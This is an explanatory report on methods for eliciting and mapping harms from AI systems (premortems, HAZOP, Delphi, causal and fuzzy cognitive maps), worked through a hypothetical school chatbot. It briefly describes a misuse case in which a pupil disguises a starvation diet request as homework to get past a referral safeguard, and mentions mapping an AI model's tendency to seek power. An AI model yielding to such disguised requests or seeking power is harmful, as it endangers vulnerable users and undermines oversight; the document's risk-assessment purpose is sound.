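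They then asked 21 people familiar with AI to use it to assess a product. The participants' comments led to 13 more features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, which matter a great deal when users may include eleven-year-olds. Participants also considered a broader range of risks and relied more on past incidents to justify their judgements.

The evidence that the software finds the right incidents is less direct. A language model picked the software's suggestions over those of a generic method 86.2 per cent of the time. But the software had learned from examples that were also rated by a language model, and the result does not show that the chosen incidents would have warned anyone about a real failure.

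Teams can also invent scenarios, in which they place a particular person in a situation and work out what happens next. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) gave lay participants a story about a harm from AI-generated media before asking who could prevent it, so that everyone understood the kind of harm being discussed. A misuse case is a scenario about someone who uses the system in a way its designers did not intend. It describes the person's aim, the steps they take, and the safeguard that should stop them. At the school, a pupil who wants to starve herself might describe a 1,000-calorie meal plan as cookery homework. The safeguard would be the referral rule, and the case shows how she gets past it.

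Govers and colleagues adapted two group methods for producing scenarios. In a Futures Wheel, participants write a development in the middle of a page. In this case, the development was that the AI system had become mainstream. Participants write its consequences in a ring around it, the consequences of those in a second ring, and the consequences of those in a third. A group at the school might get from "every pupil has the chatbot" to "pupils ask teachers fewer questions" and then to "teachers no longer notice who is struggling". In empathy mapping, participants choose a stakeholder and write down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. The workshop groups chose one stakeholder they could relate to and one they could not.

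Both methods help with effects that nobody has seen, and the wheel can also show how one effect leads to another. For the chatbot companion, Govers and colleagues report a clear advantage over free-form brainstorming. However, they ran ten workshops across ten combinations of method, topic and AI assistance, so one unusually good group could have made a method look better than it is. All the participants also had university degrees. The wheel's rules can exclude unfamiliar harms, because participants add a consequence to the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible. A team looking for such harms should keep a suggestion even if only one person finds it plausible, and note who doubted it.

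### Assuming that the system has failed

*Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a premortem, in which experts make a plan, imagine that it has already failed, write down possible reasons individually, and then share them with the group. The leader of a premortem at the school might say that it is next June, and that the head teacher has just switched off the chatbot for good because of what happened to a pupil. The nurse writes about a weekend, the coach about fasting, and the engineer about an update that changed the wording of the referral. The leader then asks which of these could have combined to harm the pupil.

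The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem. His *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) cites a 1989 experiment in which imagining that an event had already happened improved people's ability to identify the reasons for an outcome by 30 per cent. *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its weaknesses, whether or not they also listed its strengths. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That is a reason for caution, because a team could be reassured by solutions that nobody has tried.

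Lower confidence does not show that people found more real dangers. More direct evidence comes from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites. It reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reports that the technique greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence is encouraging but not independent, because the reviewers' own colleagues used and liked the method.

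Guide words are a more methodical way to imagine failure. They come from hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the team divides the system into parts, lists the attributes of each part, and combines every attribute with short words such as "no", "more", "early" and "other than". Each combination is a possible deviation from what the designers intended, and the team discusses what could cause it and what would follow. For the school, some of the combinations would look like this:

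| Attribute | Guide word | Question for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in conversation | Too much | What does a pupil give up to talk for three hours a night? |
| Nurse's response | Too late | What happens between Friday night and Monday morning? |
| Purpose of the conversation | Other than | What do pupils want from it, if not homework? |

HAZOP assumes that problems arise only through deviations from the intended design, which fits poorly with the Friday night example, where everything works as somebody intended. Guide words change one attribute at a time, so they are better at finding effects that nobody has seen than combinations. Trying every pair soon becomes impractical. With 12 attributes and eight guide words, a team has 96 deviations to discuss, but more than 4,000 pairs of deviations in different attributes. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML*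 (2016) mentions this explosion of cases as a limitation and adds that success depends greatly on the analyst and on how the team works together.

### Why a checklist is not enough

In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Rainer and Menon (2025) argue that creativity and collaboration are essential for finding less familiar ethical hazards. Unfairness and lack of transparency already appear in standards and guidance, so a team can look them up. Cultural flattening (the loss of differences between cultures) and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as a person) are harder to identify. Rainer and Menon propose techniques based on HAZOP to give creative discussion some structure.

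The argument is plausible for the school. The words "too much" and "warmth" do not contain the idea that a lonely child may come to trust a program more than her sister. Someone has to think of it, and may need both the nurse's knowledge of children and the engineer's knowledge of the program to do so. Govers and colleagues offer some support, since people in their workshops thought of more systemic and longer-term risks than an AI tool suggested.

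But discussing ideas in a group can make people less creative. They have to wait for others to finish speaking, which psychologists call production blocking, and they hold back ideas that might sound foolish. Having people write down their ideas individually before the discussion addresses both problems and takes ten minutes. Govers and colleagues kept their groups to between four and seven people, because smaller groups may think of too narrow a range of ideas and dominant speakers in larger groups keep the others waiting.

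### How perceived harms vary by domain and role

People in different roles may notice different harms, so a team could show them the same case and compare their answers. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) presents a method for doing this. It uses short stories about AI systems, each with a flaw in one of five areas: the data, the measurements, the design of the model, the testing or the way an organisation used the system. Each flaw appears in one story about diagnosing disease and one about hiring. In one story, developers had tested a program for finding tooth decay only in well-equipped city clinics, so it missed cavities in images from older X-ray machines elsewhere.

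The participants were 251 students at two European universities. Most studied computer science, and most were aged 18 to 25. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each read two stories. They imagined themselves as a patient or job applicant, a developer, or the hospital or company, and chose up to two harms from a list. Those who imagined being a patient or applicant also answered a question about harms to marginalised groups. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

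Whatever the flaw, worse health and well-being was the most common or joint most common choice for patients, with 47 to 80 per cent choosing it. For job applicants, lost opportunities was the most common choice for four of the five flaws. Participants who imagined developing a diagnostic system often chose damage to their own well-being. Answers for developers of hiring systems varied more, and 56 per cent chose loss of control when the company used the system in a way its designers had not planned. Participants often chose stereotyping for groups of patients and demeaning treatment for groups of applicants.

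These differences between domains and roles look large, but the study did not test them statistically. It tested only whether answers differed between the five flaws within each of eight combinations of domain and role. The evidence of a difference was strong only for marginalised groups of patients (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). Four more combinations had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which Tantalaki and colleagues treat as tentative. The study had between 14 and 19 answers for each flaw and role, and one of the associations it picked out rests on two answers out of 17.

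The students were also guessing about harms to other people. Some chose violence as a harm in stories that contained none. Many said that a hospital would suffer worse "health and well-being", which Tantalaki and colleagues interpret as damage to its reputation. Nobody could name a harm that was missing from the list, and the researchers had removed harms to society as a whole because these are hard to trace to one developer's decision. After its open interviews, the school could still use the format by giving the same story to real pupils, parents, nurses and engineers to learn which harms they disagree about and who disagrees with whom.

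### How a majority can erase a harm

Tantalaki and colleagues included a harm in their summary of the answers if at least half of the respondents chose it. In a story about a hospital that judged the risks of pregnancy mainly by age, 80 per cent of respondents chose worse health as a harm to patients and 40 per cent chose alienation, so the summary left out alienation. The statistical analysis later included it again. Developers often use a similar rule when several people rate whether an AI system's output is safe, and the raters in the minority may be the people the output would hurt.

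*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compared how demographic groups rated the safety of AI-generated images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set into a verdict of safe or unsafe. South Asian raters flagged several violent and explicit images that the others missed, and Black raters did the same for violent images. Differences between age groups were small for both kinds of image.

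A little arithmetic shows how completely such a harm can vanish. Suppose that one pupil in ten has had an eating disorder and recognises a cheerful reply about "clean eating" as encouragement to starve, while the other nine see nothing wrong. The vendor asks five pupils at random and goes by the majority. The probability that at least three of the five belong to the minority is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009

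So the vendor would label the reply unsafe less than 1 per cent of the time, even though every pupil with relevant experience objects to it. The chance of at least one objection from five pupils is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and it rises to 88 per cent with 20 pupils. A vendor that investigates every objection would have a good chance of finding the harm. If it kept the majority rule, adding raters would make it even less likely to find the harm.

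A rater may object to a reply without having spotted a hidden harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's replies about mental health. One gave 332 of 360 replies a 2 for boundary-setting, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. The study attributes this to different standards rather than noise, and the strict expert's comments did emphasise cultural context and engagement with the patient. But someone who gives nearly every reply a 2 will also give a 2 to nearly every reply a colleague likes, so these scores do little to separate better replies from worse ones. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measures of how groups' ratings respond to severity, which could help distinguish a strict rater from an indiscriminate one. The vendor would still have to ask raters for their reasons, because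 no one can tell from a score what the rater saw.

The Delphi method collects reasons systematically. A coordinator sends the same question to every participant, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The coordinator returns a summary without names, participants revise their answers if they wish, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing. For example, the head teacher might guess that nine in ten pupils would follow a referral at night, while the nurse guesses three in ten. The head teacher may lower her guess after reading an anonymous comment about the nurse's hours. Any remaining disagreement about whether three in ten is good enough is about values.

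Delphi therefore suits disputed harms best. But a coordinator who wants agreement may wear down the one participant who is right, so the record should keep the reasons for every minority view. Govers and colleagues shortlisted six of 30 methods, including Delphi, but chose two of the others for their workshops, so their results give no evidence that Delphi finds more harms.

### What distorts the answers

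An interviewer who asks "Does the chatbot make you lonely?" has already supplied the harm. Lists and examples also steer answers, though less strongly, so participants should give their own ideas before they see any list. Participants in workshops run by Govers and colleagues disliked an early AI tool that offered ideas unprompted, and one worried that even the later version, which waited for requests, "can influence us". Another noticed that people under time pressure became less critical of its suggestions. Participants felt this influence, but their comments don't establish how many ideas they missed because of it. A school could measure that by giving half the pupils an open question and the other half a list. Testing the wording first also helps, though Tantalaki and colleagues tested theirs with 30 students and some participants still misread the options.

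Vivid recent events make people overlook less dramatic harms. In the week after a news story about a chatbot and a suicide, everyone will mention suicide but may not think of a girl who has stopped ringing her sister. Working through guide words makes people consider the less dramatic harms too. Collections of incidents help less, because they probably favour events that attracted reporters.

Frequency data can correct how people rank the harms they have already named. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of dangerous requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For self-harm, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test requests, and such requests made up about 0.05 per cent of a sample of real requests. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in 100,000 real requests is a self-harm request that the model does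 not refuse. The rate for teenagers at night could be much higher, and a rare harm may still be the worst one. Yu and colleagues do not test whether this calculation improves people's judgement.

Deference can silence even experts. McDermott (2023) describes a class on premortems in which Klein showed the audience his agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed something odd in the order of events but gave him the benefit of the doubt. The silence turned out to be part of the lesson. A pupil will find it harder still to contradict her head teacher, so the school should interview pupils without teachers present, let people write before they talk, and have the most senior person speak last. Anonymous rounds let people comment without having to speak in front of others. Klein's account of premortems and the review at Savannah River support giving people explicit permission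 to criticise, but neither isolates the effect of any one of these precautions.

Developers may keep quiet because they fear blame, since the engineer who notices that the filter misses slang may also have built it. Klein recommends the premortem partly because it makes it safe for worried insiders to speak. Everyone has been asked to explain an imagined failure, so pointing out a flaw is part of the exercise. In a paper published by the Atlantic Council (2017), practitioners who ran premortems in the US government write that they did so in a trusted group and without a written record, because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. This protects the speakers but leaves no record of the flaws for anyone to follow up.

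A vendor could instead record the hazard without naming the person who raised it, have someone outside the engineers' line of management collect the reports, and promise that the reports will not affect performance reviews. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from practitioners' experience. The promise matters more than anonymity in a team of four engineers, because everyone can guess who knew about the slang.

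## How does a causal map record harms that cause one another?

A causal map records each statement about cause and effect as an arrow from the cause to the effect, and joins arrows that have a cause or effect in common. For example, one pupil tells an interviewer that she has stopped ringing her friends since she began talking to the chatbot at night. Another says she talks to it because she has fallen out with her friends. The joined arrows form a loop that neither pupil described, in which night-time use leads to isolation and isolation leads to more night-time use.

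The political scientist Robert Axelrod developed maps like this in *Structure of Decision* (1976) and called them cognitive maps. He worked from documents, including the records of a British committee that debated policy towards Persia in 1918. When a speaker said that one thing affected another, a coder drew an arrow from cause to effect, with a plus sign if the cause promoted the effect and a minus sign if it hindered it. An analyst could then compare what politicians said they believed with what they decided.

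In the late 1970s, the management scientist Colin Eden began drawing such maps with clients, who could correct them. He kept his clients' wording because he shared the psychologist George Kelly's view that people make sense of events through their own sets of concepts. He and Fran Ackermann later ran workshops where groups built maps on a shared screen. In *Using Causal Mapping with Group Support Systems*, they reflect on using this method to reconstruct what went wrong in eight large engineering and construction projects. The contractors planned to claim compensation, typically more than $20 million, so they had reason to prefer some causes to others.

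*Systemic Risk Assessment* (Ackermann, Eden and colleagues, 2007) describes a "Risk Filter", which staff complete to find where a new project is exposed to risk. It came from the team's work at a multinational company, where they had studied several projects with massive cost overruns. By the end of May 2003, 450 people had completed the filter, on more than 60 major projects.

### The Shetland workshops

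In the early 2010s the Shetland Islands, north of Scotland, got most of their energy from one ageing power station and had no cable to the mainland grid. The electricity company had to plan a replacement that would last at least 20 years, and it was testing renewable energy and smart-grid technology to inform the design. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2014) describe in *Systemic risk elicitation* how causal maps can involve stakeholders in such a project and show how its risks interact. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2012) had already set out the procedure in *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world*.

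Each of the three workshops lasted four to five hours and had 8 to 16 participants. University researchers and the company's project managers attended one, islanders such as councillors and wind farm owners attended another, and the company's technical staff attended the third. The regulator and a key supplier did not take part.

Participants worked in pairs at laptops and typed in any risk they could think of, including political and environmental ones. The risks appeared on a shared screen, where other pairs could build on them, and participants could contribute anonymously. The facilitator grouped the risks into themes as they arrived, which kept the screen readable and made gaps easier to see.

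Participants then linked the risks with arrows. An arrow from risk A to risk B meant "Risk A may lead to Risk B". Explaining an arrow often led people to think of new risks. The arrows need no plus or minus sign as long as every statement describes something going wrong.

Next, the facilitator picked out the risks with substantial links both in and out. The pairs rated the impact of each risk from 0 to 100. They also judged which risks were most probable in the next six months, and which by 2013, when the company had to confirm its choice of energy sources to the regulator.

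After the workshops, the researchers sent out workbooks so that people could add risks and links, but got little back. Interviews with individual participants produced more material. The three maps had 145 statements with 150 links, 207 with 290, and 156 with 197, or about 1.0, 1.4 and 1.3 links per statement. The least dense map came from the first workshop, a pilot that spent more of its time on themes. A map's density therefore depends partly on how a group spends its workshop time, so it is not a reliable measure of how entangled the risks are.

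The researchers looked for the statements with the most influence, both on their neighbours and across the whole map, and then looked for feedback loops. They kept the three maps separate because the company wanted to know which group had raised each point. Points that appeared in all three maps carried more weight.

Howick, Ackermann and colleagues evaluated the results of the work in *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice*. In a fourth workshop, 13 months after the technical staff's first, participants examined how the risks had changed. Uncertainties from the maps went into a decision tree (a diagram of choices and their possible outcomes) for the size, design and location of the new plant. The company said the workshops had changed which risks it assessed, including those it reported to the regulator, and it ran similar workshops on later projects.

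Participants were positive about the workshop. One said it "covered lots of potential risks that we hadn't thought about before", and another contrasted it with traditional assessments, in which "you 'go where you know'". But the second of the company's two project managers struggled to give examples of any effect on daily risk assessment. Howick and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without the workshops, and they were evaluating their own work. The evidence that people found the method useful is stronger than the evidence that it made the project safer.

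People who had not attended found the maps overwhelming and preferred lists, so the researchers reported a mixture of maps and lists. A school should expect its governors to react the same way, and could show them one small part of a map at a time.

### Drawing a map step by step

A team at the school could follow a similar procedure, using plus and minus signs.

1. Write each statement as something that can rise or fall. "The chatbot" cannot, but "hours of evening use" can.
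2. Merge duplicates and keep the original wordings. A father's "dependence" and a product manager's "engagement" may both refer to hours of evening use, in which case they share a node, with both words beside it. If the father means that his daughter cannot stop when she wants to, that needs a node of its own.
3. Draw the arrows with signs. A plus means that more of the cause brings more of the effect, and a minus that it brings less. It helps to ask the question in reverse too, for instance whether pupils who cut down their evening use sleep better.
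4. Ask what causes each node and what follows from it. The team can stop when it reaches something that somebody minds for its own sake, or a cause that nobody involved could influence.
5. Mark contested links with a dashed line, and note who disputes them and why. The father says the chatbot drew his daughter away from her friends, while she says she had already fallen out with them. Both arrows stay on the map until there is evidence, such as the dates of her messages, to decide between them.
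6. Look for central nodes, clusters and feedback loops. A central node has many links or influences much of the map. A cluster is a group of nodes with many arrows among themselves and few to the rest, so one person should probably manage those harms together.

The team classifies a loop by counting its minus signs. If the number is zero or even, a rise in any node leads to a further rise in that node, and the loop is reinforcing. If the number is odd, the rise leads to a fall in that node, and the loop is balancing. For example, evening use raises sleep loss, sleep loss makes parents more likely to confiscate the phone, and confiscation lowers evening use. Only the last link has a minus sign, so the loop is balancing and limits itself.

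### The school chatbot's map

Suppose that the interviews and workshops at the school produce these six arrows, all with plus signs:

| Cause | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Evening use | Sleep loss | Pupils type in bed after midnight |
| Evening use | Withdrawal from friends | Time with the chatbot replaces calls and visits |
| Evening use | Reliance on its answers | Pupils get used to asking it first |
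| Withdrawal from friends | Evening use | A pupil with nobody to ring opens the chatbot |
| Sleep loss | Reliance on its answers | Tired pupils accept an answer without working it out |
| Reliance on its answers | Uncaught wrong advice | Nobody compares the answer with a book or a friend's opinion |

Evening use has the most links, and its arrows lead directly or indirectly to every other node. A ten o'clock cut-off could therefore reduce all the harms on the map, unless lonely pupils moved to another chatbot, a possibility for which the map has no node yet. Lessons in checking answers would act on every route to uncaught wrong advice, because each one passes through reliance, but they would leave pupils just as tired and isolated.

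Uncaught wrong advice has one arrow leading into it and none leading out. If the school rated only well-connected statements, as the Shetland facilitator did, it would leave out the advice on fasting. The school should also rate every outcome that somebody considers unacceptable, however few links it has.

A conventional risk register would list the same five items on separate lines, each with someone responsible for it. Parents would be responsible for sleep, form tutors for friendships, teachers for reliance, and the vendor for wrong advice. Ackermann and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that such registers do not account for one risk making others worse, or for a group of risks mattering more than the sum of its members.

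This could mislead the school, as an example with invented numbers shows. At first, 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers contain wrong advice, and pupils fail to catch a quarter of it, so 0.5 per cent of all answers contain uncaught wrong advice. The vendor then halves the errors to 1 per cent. Meanwhile, pupils sleep less and rely on the chatbot more, until they miss three quarters of its errors. Uncaught wrong advice rises to 0.75 per cent of answers, although the vendor's line in the register records a success.

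Governments also treat risks separately. *Accounting for Systemic Risk in Analysis of Crisis Scenarios* reports that national risk assessments in OECD countries rarely mention and never account for systemic risk, which arises from connections within and between sectors.

### How harms act on one another

Sleep loss and withdrawal will often affect the same pupils, because evening use causes both. On this map, withdrawal can also reduce a pupil's sleep by raising her evening use, but sleep loss does not lead to withdrawal. A later start to the school day might therefore restore her sleep, but it would not reduce her withdrawal from friends. Someone who knew only that tired pupils tend to be lonely might expect a later start to help with both.

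In a cascade, one harm causes the next. For example, using a chatbot in the evening makes a pupil lose sleep, tiredness makes her rely on the chatbot, and relying on it makes her miss its mistakes. Better sleep would interrupt this route, but evening use would still lead directly to reliance.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on similar cascades in workplaces. For example, an unclear division of tasks can reduce people to passively monitoring an AI system, which makes them complacent and less aware of what is happening. Safeguards can start cascades too. Detailed explanations meant to make an AI system's output easier to judge can overload busy clinicians and lead them to trust the output without checking it. The school should therefore add every proposed safeguard to its map as a node and ask what else that safeguard would cause.

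A reinforcing loop can continue after its original cause has gone. A pupil might start using the chatbot every evening because her best friend is abroad for a month. By the time the friend comes home, the pupil has stopped answering messages from the rest of the group, and they have stopped inviting her. *Elicitation, analysis and mitigation of systemic pandemic risks* (2021) describes a real and much larger loop, in which Covid-19 disrupted health care and other infrastructure, and the damaged infrastructure then made health care harder to provide. Removing the original cause may not end a loop like the pupil's, in which case the school would have to weaken one of the arrows, perhaps with an evening club.

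One harm can also conceal another. Reliance on the chatbot makes pupils less likely to notice its mistakes, though it does not make the mistakes more frequent. A head teacher who counts complaints could therefore see an improvement while the damage grows. The map can show this if it has separate nodes for wrong advice that pupils follow and wrong advice that they report. Reliance raises the first and lowers the second. Withdrawal conceals harm in a similar way, as it did for the pupil who stopped ringing her sister. To find such links, the team can ask who would notice each harm and what might stop them.

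Some harms occur only when two conditions hold at once. On the Friday night described earlier, a pupil who had taken too many tablets confided only in the chatbot, and the nurse was away until Monday. The referral could have worked if the nurse had been there, and a friend could have called an ambulance if the pupil had still confided in one.

Plain arrows cannot express this. An arrow from each condition to "no one helps the pupil" would look the same if either condition were enough by itself. The problem remains if the team gives the arrows strengths and adds up their effects. Let A be 1 if the pupil confides only in the chatbot and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 if the nurse is away, and let H be 1 if no one helps. Adding the effects gives

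H = aA + bB

where a and b are the strengths of the two arrows. Since the pupil's isolation alone does not produce the harm, a must be 0. The nurse's absence alone does not produce it either, so b must also be 0. But then H is 0 even when both conditions hold, which is the case the team is worried about. The rule it needs is H = A × B, which is 1 only when A and B are both 1.

When two conditions cause a harm only in combination, the simplest way to record this is to run an arrow from each into a small junction marked "and", with a single arrow from there to the harm. The team can also write the combination as its own node, such as "a pupil who confides only in the chatbot is in danger while the nurse is away", or draw an arrow from the nurse's absence to the middle of another arrow, to show that her absence changes how well a referral works. The junction is the easiest to read, and it shows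 that removing either condition prevents the harm. For example, the school could prevent it by paying for a weekend nurse, even if pupils are still lonely.

Finding these combinations is harder than drawing them. As with guide words, there are too many pairs to discuss, and the second Shetland map has 21,321. A team can start with the arrows that lead to unacceptable outcomes and ask whether each always holds or holds only when something else is also true. Near misses are a good source of answers, because whatever prevented the harm was a condition the map had left out.

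### Diagrams that run in one direction

Many risk diagrams follow chains of events to or from a single risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommends two of these, the fishbone and the bow tie. To draw a fishbone, analysts start from one risk and work back to its sources by repeatedly asking why it might occur. A bow tie puts the risk in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, and also shows the measures meant to prevent it or limit the damage.

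These diagrams are simple, and the bow tie shows where the safeguards are, which a causal map does only if someone adds them. But they have no natural way to show a loop. In a bow tie about excessive evening use, withdrawal from friends would have to be entered twice, as a cause and as a consequence, and a reader could easily treat the two entries as unrelated.

Fault trees also work back from one unwanted event, but they have "and" gates for causes that must occur together, so they can express the Friday night example better than a plain causal map. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests that fault trees may be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic risks from AI, which can involve economic and political interactions as well as technical failures. The school could use a causal map to find which harms are connected, then draw a bow tie or fault tree for the few outcomes it fears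 most.

### Causal mapping for AI developers

In 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommended causal mapping to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Its description of the steps draws on both the Shetland study and IEC 31010, an international risk assessment standard. The standard's 2019 edition also refers to the Shetland method, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Enhancing decision-making through new modelling methods of dependent risks*.

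One suggested map would link a model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies to show which enable or hinder others. For example, a company could examine how a model's awareness of its own situation affects any tendency to seek power, and use the answer to decide what to test. Another map would trace how an external audit scheme affects competition between companies, and could help people decide whether auditors should publish their findings. Experts from rival companies might even work on the same map, because software lets people contribute remotely and anonymously.

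Researchers had already tried the method on AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* cites a 2021 study by Cremer and Whittlestone, who mapped milestones on the way to AI that could transform society. They concluded that memory, internal representations, and the ability to account for things that cannot be observed might be crucial enablers, and therefore useful warning signs. It also cites Losi's 2023 map of feedback loops in AI regulation. In one loop, ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. More recently, Ahmed and colleagues proposed a model of how six groups of risks interact when people work with AI. They derived it from published research and present it as a basis for future testing.

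Cities have gone further in using the method. *The risk systemicity questionnaire* describes workshops in which representatives of seven European cities mapped how their main risks affect one another. These maps became the basis for a questionnaire. According to the University of Strathclyde, planners in Glasgow, Kristiansand, San Sebastian and Rome used the questionnaire in 2017, and the results informed each city's plan for coping with crises. The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, so it had a strong incentive to report successes.

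*Risk assessment at AGI companies* considers causal mapping relatively simple and not very time-consuming, but warns that leading the group can be "somewhat challenging". The Shetland workshops suggest why, since the facilitator grouped the risks, kept up with several pairs typing at once, and decided which risks the group would rate. A different facilitator could have led the same people to different priorities. Software helps, although most of it costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

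Causal maps also don't show how likely an effect is. An arrow that means "may lead to" looks the same whether the effect follows every week or once in a century. Some versions give the arrows numerical strengths, but someone has to supply those numbers.

The most serious limit is that the arrows record what people believe. If 16 people agree on an arrow, the team has learned only that they share a belief, which they may have got from the same newspaper article. A missing arrow is even weaker evidence, because the group may have run out of time.

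Merging statements from different people can produce a loop that exists for none of them. The pupil who stopped ringing her friends may use the chatbot for the same hour every night, however isolated she becomes. The pupil who had fallen out with her friends may have lost no more since. The loop would then describe neither girl. Before treating it as a reinforcing loop, the school should ask whether any one pupil has experienced every link in it. A few volunteers could keep a weekly note of their evening chatbot use and the friends they have spoken to. After a term, the school could see whether more chatbot use is followed by less contact with friends, and whether less contact is followed by more use.

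## What can be calculated from a causal map, and when does the calculation mislead?

A team that puts a number on each arrow of a causal map can calculate how a change in one part of the map would spread to the rest, provided that the map is right. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced such maps in 1986 as an extension of Axelrod's and called them fuzzy cognitive maps. "Fuzzy" refers to the strengths of the arrows. Usually a participant calls an effect weak, medium or strong, and the analyst turns the word into a number, conventionally between −1 and 1.

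### Weights, degrees and centrality

Suppose pupils, parents and teachers have rated the six arrows on the school chatbot's map, with the invented results below. Each column is a cause and each row is an effect, so the 0.6 in the top row means that withdrawal from friends raises evening use with a strength of 0.6.

| Effect | Use | Withdrawal | Sleep loss | Reliance | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
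| Use | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep loss | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliance | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

This table is the map's weight matrix. (Some authors swap the rows and columns.) Ignoring minus signs, the sum of a node's row is its in-degree, the total strength of the arrows leading into it, and the sum of its column is its out-degree, the total strength of the arrows leading out. *Participatory Ecosystem Management Planning at Tuzla Lake (Turkey) Using Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* defines a node's centrality as its in-degree plus its out-degree.

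Evening use has an in-degree of 0.6 and an out-degree of 1.5, so its centrality, the sum of the two, is 2.1. Centrality is 1.4 for reliance, 1.1 for withdrawal, 0.9 for sleep loss and 0.7 for wrong advice. Wrong advice ranks last because it has only one arrow. Centrality doesn't measure how bad an outcome is, so that needs a separate rating.

### Following a push through the map

Now suppose that the vendor gives the chatbot a voice that pupils like, and this pushes evening use up by 1 on the map's scale, which has no units. In the simplest calculation, each node's new value is the sum of its causes' current values, each multiplied by the strength of its arrow, plus any push from outside:

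x(n+1) = Wx(n) + p

Here x(n) is the list of values at step n, W is the weight matrix and p is the push. At the first step, use is 1 and everything else is 0. At the second, withdrawal becomes 0.5, sleep loss 0.6 and reliance 0.4. At the third, withdrawal raises use by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 1.3, and wrong advice rises from 0 to 0.28.

The loop between use and withdrawal returns 30 per cent of every rise in use. This fraction is the loop's gain, the product of its two weights. The additions get smaller each time, so use settles at

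1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

The other nodes settle too, and the map reaches a steady state, in which another step changes nothing. The school can then change an arrow, repeat the calculation and compare the results. An evening club might, at best, remove the arrow from withdrawal to use, because lonely pupils would have somewhere else to go. Starting the school day later might remove the arrow from use to sleep loss. Lessons in checking answers might halve the strength of the arrow from reliance to wrong advice.

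| Change | Use | Withdrawal | Sleep loss | Reliance | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Evening club | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Later start | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lessons in checking | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

The club lowers wrong advice by 30 per cent, although the arrow it removes is not about advice. The club stops the loop from amplifying use, so everything that follows from use shrinks in proportion. Few people would notice this effect from the map, and fewer would guess its size. Lessons in checking reduce wrong advice the most, by half.

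### How much depends on the weights

The school would have to trust its weights to act on these figures. The later start appears slightly better than the club at reducing wrong advice, but the order would reverse if the arrow from sleep loss to reliance had a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.3. No group of parents can tell 0.25 from 0.3, so the school should treat the two options as equally effective.

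The loop is even more sensitive. It multiplies the push by 1/(1 − gain), which rises slowly at first and then very fast:

| Weights of the loop's two arrows | Gain | Steady state of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 | None |

At a gain of 1, each trip round the loop adds as much as the one before, so use grows without limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the last, and the formula still gives a result, but one that makes no sense. At a gain of 1.21, for example, it gives −4.8, which would mean that making the chatbot more attractive led pupils to use it less.

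A team can reach this point without noticing. In their worked example, Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014), in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps*, translate "strong" as 0.8, while Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues use 1. If a pupil calls both of the loop's arrows strong, use rises to 2.78 on one scale and has no steady state on the other, although she has said the same thing. (Dadaşer Çelik and colleagues squeezed their values between 0 and 1, so their own calculations could not run away like this.)

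The gains of loops that share a node also add up. Suppose someone points out that pupils who cannot sleep open the chatbot, and the team adds an arrow with a weight of 0.6 from sleep loss to chatbot use. The total gain rises from 0.30 to 0.66, and the steady state of wrong advice more than doubles, from 0.58 to 1.19. So leaving out one arrow can change the result more than any error in the weights the team argued about.

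A simple check rules out runaway growth. Knight and colleagues show that a linear map settles if every row of the matrix adds up to less than 1, ignoring signs and leaving out nodes that only drive the others. These row sums are the nodes' in-degrees, and the largest on the school's original map is 0.7, so it passes. A map that fails the check may still settle, but the team has to calculate the matrix's eigenvalues to find out.

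### How much depends on the function

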